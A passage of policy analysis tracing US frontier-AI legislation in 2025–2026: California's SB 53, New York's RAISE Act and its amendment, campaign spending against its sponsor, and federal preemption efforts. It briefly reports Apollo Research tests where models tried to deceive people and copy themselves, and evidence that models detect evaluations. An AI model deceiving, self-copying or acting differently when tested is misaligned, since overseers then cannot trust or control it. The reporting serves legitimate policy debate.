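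Their more useful proposal was for laws that produce evidence. If companies disclose their test results, outsiders can examine models, employees can raise concerns and someone collects accident reports, officials will know more when they next have to decide. Such a law partly escapes the dilemma because it lets officials act early while also informing their later decisions, but it won't prevent the harm if the danger arrives before the evidence does.

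Newsom had asked for a trajectory, but the report gives no date for AGI, which it calls "an uncertain variable" that could shape AI's costs and benefits. According to the report, experts disagree about how to define AGI, whether anyone can build it, and when. They disagree almost as much about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some think these risks are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months.

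### The companies' own warnings

Bommasani and colleagues were more definite about what had changed since the veto. They wrote that evidence had grown that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that the companies' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps". Their main examples all came from the first half of 2025:

- Anthropic wrote in February that its next model had a "substantial probability" of needing stronger safeguards. It designed these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
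- OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that line "in the near future".
- Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. It thought a revision "in the next few months" might reach a level at which the model could cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten or more.

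These are still short-timeline claims, but they are much easier to check than a forecast of AGI. Each claim names a capability, and each company had tested a current model against a threshold it had set in advance. Amodei had given the Senate only conclusions in 2023, but by 2025 companies were releasing each model with documents that outsiders could at least dispute.

The evidence had weaknesses too. The companies chose the tests and thresholds and graded their own results. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but the comparison used written questions, and answering those is different from helping a novice in a laboratory. They also cite new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which could lead evaluators to underestimate the danger. The tests could therefore err in either direction. Admitting that a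 product may help people make weapons seems a poor way to sell it, although a company might seem to gain from advertising how powerful its models are.

Companies had disclosed all this voluntarily, which gave lawmakers a separate reason to act. If OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing the results, California would have lost much of its evidence. The legislature makes this point in the law's findings, noting that the major developers already publish frameworks but not all developers report consistently or sufficiently.

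### Where the record says danger is near

The law does not mention AGI or give a date for its arrival. Its sixteen findings describe AI as "rapidly evolving" and refer to concern that advanced systems "could" have catastrophic capabilities. The only danger they explicitly place "in the future" is that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks and need another law. The word "imminent" appears only in the 24-hour reporting rule.

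The privacy committee's analysts were bolder, writing in both July and September that companies were racing to build AGI and that "the finish line may not be far away". They defined AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". They cited Altman as saying that AGI could be "a few thousand days" away, and Amodei as thinking it might come sooner. Altman's September 2024 essay used that phrase about superintelligence, which is more advanced than AGI. Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and late 2032. The analysts added that some experts doubted whether such "vaguely-defined milestones" were imminent or even attainable.

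The committee's July analysts stopped relying on AGI when they argued for specific amendments. They quoted OpenAI's "near future" and Google's "next few months" to show that companies judge danger by capability thresholds, and concluded that the bill should require companies to disclose those thresholds. A short-timeline claim thus directly supported a clause in the bill. But the existence of the thresholds justified the clause, and they would have been worth disclosing even if Google had expected to reach its own in ten years.

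The floor analysis by state Senate Rules Committee staff (2025) says, without taking a side, that debates about AI safety "often center on timing", with some people worried about stifling innovation and others worried about waiting until harm is undeniable. It also quotes the bill's sponsors, who said that SB 53 would address risks with "unclear but growing evidence" and gather more evidence about them.

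Wiener's statement to the committees stressed the growing evidence and gave no timeline. In September his office published *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements in which Stuart Russell said that researchers and company leaders agree AI "could potentially cause catastrophes in the near future". Russell then complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, an argument that does not depend on catastrophe being near. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes another statement, about the expert report, that rapid progress means policymakers "must act with haste".

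### Anthropic, OpenAI and the trade groups

In September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in a letter that the privacy committee quoted, arguing against waiting for Washington. Anthropic gave California no date for powerful AI, although it had given the White House one in March. That may be because its argument didn't need one, since Congress had no frontier AI law and models were improving in the meantime.

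Anthropic also argued that as models become more powerful, companies may be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals, and that a law binding all of them removes some of that temptation. This is a good reason to turn voluntary promises into legal duties. The argument also suited Anthropic, which said it already did most of what the bill required and so would have to change little under a rule that constrained its competitors. The company contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the previous year's efforts, a harsher description than Amodei had given of the amended SB 1047.

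The September analysis does not list OpenAI, Meta or Andreessen Horowitz as supporters or opponents. But OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat a company as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. The final law allows a small part of what OpenAI requested. The emergency office may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if that standard is at least roughly as strict. A voluntary agreement would not excuse a company from publishing its framework.

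The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the technology trade group TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators made further changes. Their joint letter does not argue that catastrophic risks are hypothetical or distant, a common objection to SB 1047. It even criticises the bill for neglecting "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

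The three groups wanted the law to cover risky models whatever the size of their developer, and they had the expert report on their side. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that a threshold based on a company's size could miss small firms with powerful models, citing DeepSeek. But dropping the revenue test would not necessarily catch such a firm, because an efficient model might also use fewer than 10^26 operations. The groups' other objections were about costs and confidentiality:

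- Quarterly reports on internal use could expose secrets to hackers or foreign governments.
- Companies might not know the facts of an incident within 15 days.
- A fine of $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct mistakes.
- AI did not need its own whistleblower law.

The second and third objections look weak given the law's final text. Developers can amend an incident report later, and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million. The worry about secrecy is more reasonable, since a spy would want a file of unreleased risk assessments. The law exempts those assessments from public-records requests and requires the emergency office to limit access to them, so their secrecy depends largely on how well that office protects its computers.

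### Newsom's reasons for signing

Newsom told the state Senate that the law would establish "state-level oversight" of advanced AI, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he also presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". He therefore argued for moving first much as Anthropic did, but emphasized Washington's inaction more than the speed of AI.

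SB 53 does not answer Newsom's 2024 objection to covering only the largest models. It uses the same threshold of computing operations as SB 1047 and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. But it demands less of those companies, requiring them to explain their safety practices, whereas SB 1047 could have made it illegal to release a model. Newsom also now had a report from experts he had chosen, which made the bill easier to sign.

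### Whether disclosure is enough if the forecasts are right

If Anthropic's or Altman's forecast is correct, a company could train a model that helps novices make biological weapons, publish a summary that admits the danger, and release the model without breaking SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed the release. Other laws might apply once people were hurt, but SB 53 gives no official the power to prevent the release. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk and calls the law "foundational but limited". The question is fair, but the paper scores the law against its own framework, so its verdict carries modest weight.

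Supporters can reply that SB 53 was meant to leave room for later laws. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said in Wiener's release that it would "help give us all the evidence we need" for informed decisions. Newsom rejected a stronger bill partly for lack of evidence. After several years of risk assessments and incident reports, legislators would be better able to write a stronger bill or to conclude that they don't need one. The realistic alternative in 2025 may well have been no law, since a stricter bill had just failed.

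That reply holds only if there is enough time. The emergency office's first yearly summary of incidents is due in January 2027. If it alarmed legislators and they moved as fast as they did on SB 53, which Wiener introduced in January and Newsom signed in September, a stronger law would probably take effect in January 2028. That would be about a year after Anthropic expected powerful AI and a year before the latest date consistent with Altman's AGI forecast. If the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is right, California has more than twenty years to spare.

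Lawmakers can get information before the yearly summary, because companies must publish their risk assessments by the time they release a model, and the emergency office can pass an incident report to the legislature or the federal government at any time. The summaries of internal use could matter even more under a short timeline. If AI systems begin to do much of the work of building their successors, the most dangerous model may be one that its developer has not released, and a law triggered only by release would miss it. But those summaries are confidential, and someone in state government has to understand them. When the attorney general was still going to receive the incident reports, the state's justice department asked for eight staff to run the scheme, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants.

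The evidence will also have gaps. Because most reportable incidents involve death or injury, the first summary could be empty even if several models had escaped their developers' control without hurting anyone. The law's definitions therefore make it easy for a legislator to mistake an empty summary for proof of safety. Earlier drafts would have covered more incidents because they required companies to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights.

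Almost everything the state learns will come from the companies. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency is "not sufficient" by itself, because developers cannot fully understand the risks of their own technology, and they called outside assessment "essential". SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require independent audits. Legislators dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, a year after the end of the period in which Altman expected AGI. Restoring it would help only if the audits began sooner.

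## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its sponsor, 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which would have made it illegal to release some models. California's legislature settled for disclosure requirements three months later. The RAISE Act's sponsors were Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblymember from Manhattan, and Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator from Brooklyn. After the bill passed, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed most of its force. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, AI executives and investors paid for a campaign against him.

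### The bill as it passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models made by distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one that is about as capable, if the computing cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have been exempt.

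Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm that a person caused with a model's help counted against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better safeguards could reasonably have prevented it.

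Before deploying a model, a large developer had to:

- put a written safety and security protocol into effect
- publish a redacted copy and let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a fuller one
- keep its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests
- put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm

It could not deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate it. Using an unreleased model to help build its successor would therefore probably have counted as deployment and fallen under the ban. SB 53 requires only a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

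Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, a failure of important controls, or a model acting without a user's request. The incident had to give evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not need to have hurt anyone. Under SB 53, most incidents count only after a death or injury.

The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even without the harm or imminent threat that SB 1047 would have required. But those caps were fixed, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train.

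An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, was even stronger. It required an annual independent audit and a public copy of the auditor's report. It also protected employees who warned of critical harm even when their employer was obeying the law, closing a gap that the "Right to Warn" letter had described. Legislators removed both parts before the vote, and nothing comparable replaced the audits. Bores said his office thought the state's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. He was probably right about much of it, since that law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

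### Hochul's changes

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators would rewrite it. New York governors often do this through a "chapter amendment", a second bill that changes the first on agreed terms. In her memorandum, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026 and finished passing it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

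The amendment replaced the June text with one modelled on SB 53. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreed changes included a revenue test for which companies the law covers, lower penalties, and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue |
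| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general ban; the company must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Casualties that count | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

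The most important change was the removal of the release ban. The June text would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release, but under the final law the company sets its own limits and the state checks whether it keeps to them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this approach, which California shares, as "trust but verify".

Some of the changes made the law stronger. The final definition of catastrophic risk, in the amendment published by the New York State Senate, includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, which the June text did not list as a separate critical harm. The new office can also write rules, which could be an advantage over California, where the legislature has to act before the law's coverage can change. That power would be most useful if capabilities advance quickly. But the office can only write rules that its statute allows, and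 the statute would be hard to interpret as giving it authority to stop a release.

Gounardes's office called the signed law "nation-leading" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended version closely tracks California's law, with a few important differences, which seems more accurate.

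The negotiations also delayed compliance. If the June text had taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, developers would have had to comply from March 2026. Instead, they had until January 2027. That was more than eighteen months after the legislature voted, and around the time Anthropic had told the White House it expected "powerful AI".

### How near the sponsors said the danger was

Bores and Gounardes used stronger language about imminence than Wiener did in his statement for SB 53. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now* (May 2025), they wrote that AI in the wrong hands posed "existential risks to humanity" and that developers, scientists and international bodies had all warned of "an imminent future" of dangerous systems. They added that this was not science fiction.

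They mostly argued from AI capabilities. A June 12 release on the New York State Senate website quoted OpenAI's warning about novices and biological threats, which California's expert group also used. It also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that "near-future" systems might lead to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* (2025), by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that the memorandum accompanying the bill cited company warnings that critical thresholds were close. The memorandum also cited tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, in which models had tried to deceive people and copy themselves.

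These claims differ in how well they support a law. OpenAI's warning came from testing a current model, so it was fairly direct evidence about biological weapons. Apollo placed models in invented scenarios, so its results are some evidence of what a model might attempt, but much weaker evidence of whether, or how soon, one could escape from a real company's computers.

At the end of July the sponsors issued a New York State Senate statement titled *Sam Altman is Right*, which used the OpenAI chief executive's warning about biological weapons to argue for their bill. "Altman and other AI leaders are making the case for us," they said. This was a good tactic against an industry that called the bill premature, but the statement added little evidence to what OpenAI had already published.

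The sponsors were vaguer about how long the state had to act, and gave no year in the statements quoted here. Gounardes told a reporter that the window for guardrails was "rapidly shrinking", and that the people who knew AI best considered the risks "incredibly likely", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. In August, Gounardes (2025), in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, claimed a growing consensus among experts that the window "may close soon". He cited the report that Newsom had commissioned in California, but the line he used says only that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely", which gives no reason to think that it will end soon.

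Some of the supporters' arguments for the RAISE Act didn't depend on a short timeline. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft saw themselves in a race for "transformative AI" in which every second counted. Like Anthropic on SB 53, he argued that a minimum standard for all of them would ease the pressure to skip safety steps. More than 100 AI researchers made the same point about a "race to the bottom" in a letter supporting state action, Fisher Phillips reports. This argument applies as long as companies believe they are racing, even if they are wrong about when transformative AI will arrive.

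In his August statement, Gounardes also pointed out that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had just agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers. If they could do that, he said, the claim that nobody could comply with the RAISE Act "was always a lie". Their agreement is good evidence that large companies can write safety plans, but weaker evidence about the June bill's ban on releases, because a company can leave a voluntary code.

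### The case against the bill

Opponents mostly argued about cost and who should regulate. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a joint letter to legislative leaders, warned of "substantial obstacles to innovation" and "unworkable burdens" that would hurt the technology business in New York and nationally. The AI Alliance (2025), writing on behalf of open-source developers, academics and non-profits, said the bill would undermine the state's position as a centre of AI innovation.

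Their worry about open models was better founded than their worry about burdens. The June bill would have made developers answer for foreseeable misuse of weights they had published, as Lofgren had feared SB 1047 would. It limited this responsibility to what the developer could reasonably have prevented, but lawyers would have had to guess how a court would apply that limit to a model that anyone could modify.

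City Journal's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) objected that the bill treated AI models as "the key leverage point" for safety, and so risked "turning a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden". Montgomery of IBM and Representative Lofgren had each made a version of this argument. The disagreement is partly about timing. A government can reasonably concentrate on weapons materials and particular uses if models give attackers only modest help, but it would want to control the models too if they will soon supply most of the missing expertise.

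NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Hochul for a veto on grounds that would also threaten SB 53. In its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), it argued that making a developer describe how it would "reduce the risk of critical harm" compels speech and so raises a First Amendment problem. It cited a case it won in 2024, in which a federal appeals court found that California had compelled speech by requiring businesses to give opinions about the potential harms of their websites. That court's rulings do not bind judges in New York, and a summary of safety tests is arguably more factual than an opinion about a website's effects on its users. But the objection does not depend on how soon AGI will arrive, so evidence about capabilities cannot answer it.

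NetChoice also said the bill would affect national security. Leading the Future, a super PAC that AI investors and executives set up in August 2025, made the race argument more bluntly, saying that Bores's legislation would "handcuff" the country's ability to lead on AI. That charge had some basis in the June bill, whose release ban could have delayed a product. But the ban applied only to models with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a company would presumably not want to release such a model whatever China was doing. The amended law is a disclosure law similar to California's, so it is unlikely to slow research much and does little to create the patchwork that industry groups complained of.

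### The money for and against Bores

Leading the Future has raised over $100 million and taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Critics cite Brockman's donation as evidence of inconsistency.

In November 2025 the super PAC chose Bores as its first target. He was running for the House seat of Jerrold Nadler, a retiring Democrat, in New York's 12th district, which covers much of central Manhattan. Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, which still contained the release ban. Attacking its sponsor then could warn other legislators as well as hurt Bores. He had also promised to pursue AI regulation in Congress, so the super PAC had a reason to keep spending after the law had become much milder.

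Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, did the spending. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the group objected to Bores's record of regulating AI, but some of its advertisements instead attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use. This was an effective subject in a heavily Democratic district, and it involved neither AGI nor China. The choice suggests that the donors doubted the argument about a race with China would win many votes in Manhattan. It doesn't show that they were insincere about the race, since political advertisers use whatever they think will move votes.

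Supporters of regulation spent more. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that groups linked to Anthropic responded to the attacks on Bores.

| Side | Approximate spending in the race | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
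| Against Bores | $8 million | Think Big |
| For Bores | $18 million | Super PACs linked to Anthropic, and one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen |

These totals come from a Politico count that City & State (2026) cites. AI companies or their executives backed both sides, which together spent about $26 million on a state legislator's congressional race. The $18 million combines Larsen's money with that of the Anthropic-linked groups, so it does not measure Anthropic's own spending. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, as it did with SB 53.

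### The June 2026 primary

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 to Micah Lasher, another Manhattan assemblymember. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to Associated Press figures in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Lasher's win is poor evidence that voters disliked the RAISE Act or were punishing a legislator for regulating AI. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists him as the bill's first co-sponsor, so voters who preferred him were choosing another supporter of the same bill.

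Bores lost even though the super PACs supporting him outspent Think Big by more than two to one. Axios concluded that the result did not simply show that super PAC money works, or signal that later candidates would back away from AI safety.

Lasher had other advantages. Nadler, who had held the seat since the 1990s, endorsed him in February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) calls him the establishment-backed candidate. The field of eight also included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer known for opposing Trump. Both took votes that might have gone to either leader.

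Bores could still have lost because of the attacks. On the election-night count, he would have tied Lasher if 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to him, and an $8 million campaign might well have moved that many. However, Axios reports that Bores became nationally known because he was Leading the Future's main target. Without the attacks, he would probably have had less attention and much less outside money, so they may have helped him overall. The vote totals don't show which effect was larger.

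Sponsoring such a law is also politically riskier than supporting it. Lasher put his name on the bill and Leading the Future did not target him, whereas Bores led the effort and faced a campaign costing millions. A legislator who watched the race might reasonably vote for the next AI bill but let somebody else introduce it. That would deter legislators from proposing new laws even if voters approved of them and the advertisements never mentioned AI.

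One Democratic primary in Manhattan is weak evidence of how a similar sponsor would do in a general election or as a Republican, and few sponsors could expect $18 million in support. Better evidence will come from how many legislators introduce frontier AI bills after June 2026, and whether those who do face the same spending without rival donors to counter it.

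## Preemption by executive order and the claim that AGI is not near, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI cited a forecast of AGI when it asked the White House for protection from state safety rules. By August two of President Trump's advisers were dismissing talk of imminent AGI, but they still wanted to keep states from setting the rules.

### Sacks and Krishnan after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, and many users found it a smaller advance than expected. That Saturday, David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

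Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post in full. Sacks disputed one forecast, a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He saw instead that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible once a take-off had begun. He also saw models specialising, some in coding and others in mathematics.

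He thought this was good for the country. With five American companies competing at the frontier, he argued, no single one could hold all the power, and the outcome he feared most, a company and the state working together to censor people, became less likely. He expected open models to offer 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. He also expected people to keep their jobs, because models could not set their own goals and somebody had to prompt them and check their work. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", but wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

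Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He said he would write about it separately.

Sacks's evidence counts against the prediction that one company would have pulled away by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since five companies with similar scores throughout could all reach it in 2027, a few months apart. It also doesn't rule out a later take-off. Altman had told the Senate in May that AI tools would start helping to create their successors, and the close competition that August shows only that this process had not yet given any company a decisive lead.

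Krishnan's claim depends on what "imminent" means. GPT-5 was decent evidence that OpenAI was not within months of unveiling AGI, but legislators need to know about the next several years. Gary Marcus, who had offhandedly told the Senate in 2023 that AGI might be 50 years away, also took GPT-5 as a sign that AGI by 2027 was unlikely, but he now estimated that it was about 8 to 15 years away. The ten-year moratorium the House had wanted would still have been in force at the early end of that range.

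Some company leaders also talked less about AGI. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that Altman, who had seemed eager earlier that year to say AGI was imminent, now said the term was not useful. He was objecting to the word, which he had already called "weakly defined" in the testimony where he predicted AGI within Trump's term. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the end of August that he still thought powerful AI could be built by the end of 2026.

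Capabilities kept improving quickly after these statements, and faster than AI experts had predicted, according to Todd's 2026 review. Hassabis also moved his AGI forecast earlier. Krishnan was wrong to treat one model's release as having settled the question of whether AGI is near, although these developments do not show that it is.

### A race without a finish line

If AGI is not near, there is no obvious point at which somebody wins the race with China. Krishnan answered at an event the following month that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and suggested measuring this by counting the tokens (pieces of text) that each country's systems process. Axios noted that these would be hard to count, especially for Chinese systems.

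Sacks had described this goal in June, before GPT-5, so the advisers did not invent it afterward to replace AGI. MeriTalk reported that he told a conference that if American technology made up about 80% of the world's computing power for AI in five years, "that means that we won".

The two ideas of the race lead to different chip policies. Amodei argued at the September event that selling American chips to China was self-defeating because even older chips could help improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that the sales slowed Huawei's development by reducing its revenue. Someone who expects AGI in two years has good reason to side with Amodei, since chips sold today could train the models that matter most, while Huawei's revenue in 2030 would come too late to matter much. Krishnan's argument is stronger if the contest will last for decades.

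He applied the same idea to state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) quotes him as saying the race was one reason "we don't want California to set the rules for AI". He compared AI to the internet in the 1990s and warned that heavy rules could stifle AI, though he accepted a government role in testing standards.

Competition for market share is a weaker reason to oppose a safety law than a race to AGI would be. A company that releases a model two weeks late loses roughly two weeks of sales, and it can win customers back. The country would lose the race for market share only if a law made American systems so expensive or so late that foreign buyers chose Chinese ones. Requiring a company with over $500 million in revenue to publish a safety plan is unlikely to do that. Many differing rules on how businesses use AI could be a heavier burden,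 particularly for small firms. But the market-share argument lasts longer, because a race to AGI ends at some point, whereas companies can compete for customers indefinitely. Its supporters may therefore never think states can safely regulate.

Sacks continued to make the race argument in 2026. In January he equated demands for more safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race, according to Bove (2026). In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he called this "concerning" and noted that a Chinese model had taken first place on a coding leaderboard for the first time. He had earlier welcomed it when five American companies were overtaking one another. The coding leaderboard ranks models on building web pages, which is a narrow test of who leads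 in AI. State safety laws are unlikely to explain the result, because New York's and Illinois's had not taken effect and California's mostly required disclosure.

### Executive Order 14365

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

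On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not mention AGI. It places the country in "the earliest days of this technological revolution" and in a race with adversaries, and says American companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. It objects that 50 different state regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The only state law it names as an example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which does not concern catastrophic risk.

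The order told federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways:

- Within 30 days, the attorney general would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- Within 90 days, the Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make the states that had them ineligible for some of the remaining federal broadband money.
- Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.
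- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that displaced conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices already did so.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has raised the main legal objection, which is that a president cannot void a state law. *Executive Order 14365*, a summary by the law firm Taft, states that the order does not overturn any existing or proposed state law. The order's text is consistent with this, since it directs agencies to act within "applicable law" and calls for a recommendation to Congress.

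The task force therefore has to persuade judges. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The conflict argument looks weak against a frontier safety law because Congress had given no agency broad authority over AI, and an agency cannot create that authority by announcing a standard. A First Amendment challenge may be a greater threat to such a law. California's SB 53 works mainly through disclosure, and the order directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosure. NetChoice had made a similar argument against the RAISE Act.

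The funding threats could work without a court ruling. If passing a bill puts a grant at risk, a legislature may drop it even if judges would have upheld it. The Senate's version of the moratorium had also relied on broadband money, but Congress itself would have set that condition.

### The March 2026 framework

The legislative recommendation came on March 20, 2026. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) describes it as a four-page document with 27 recommendations, prepared by Sacks and Kratsios. It had no legal force, and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that it did not direct federal agencies to act.

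Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the document asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". According to PBS, the proposal would bar states from regulating AI development, penalising developers when somebody else used their models unlawfully, or unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. The ban on penalising developers would rule out laws like the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which held developers responsible for some foreseeable misuse. The ban on regulating development could also threaten SB 53, if requiring developers to publish their safety practices counts as regulating development.

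The executive order included a promise to leave room for otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI, but not for rules on catastrophic risk. PBS reports that the framework did not address dangers such as out-of-control AI agents. If Congress had enacted the framework as written, states could have lost their power to regulate those dangers without any new federal rule taking its place. That gap is easier to accept if AGI is decades away, but a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon could come well before AGI.

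### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286 shows how the White House could affect a state bill without going to court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, introduced it in January 2026. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), resembles SB 53, with the same thresholds and similar duties to publish safety plans and report risks. It capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

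Fiefia's bill was stronger than California's SB 53 in two respects. It would have required developers to report a theft of model weights, or a loss of control that materially raised catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 covers these events only if someone is killed or injured. The bill would also have required a child protection plan from developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors.

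Fiefia based his case on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. He told a House committee that the company, trying to keep up with a competitor, had rushed out the model Adam was using. "This was preventable," he said, according to Route Fifty's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (2026). His argument about competitive pressure was similar to the one Anthropic and Bores had made about catastrophic risk, but it did not depend on a forecast. The Secure AI Project, which helped him present the bill, likewise said that major risks "are already here", according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

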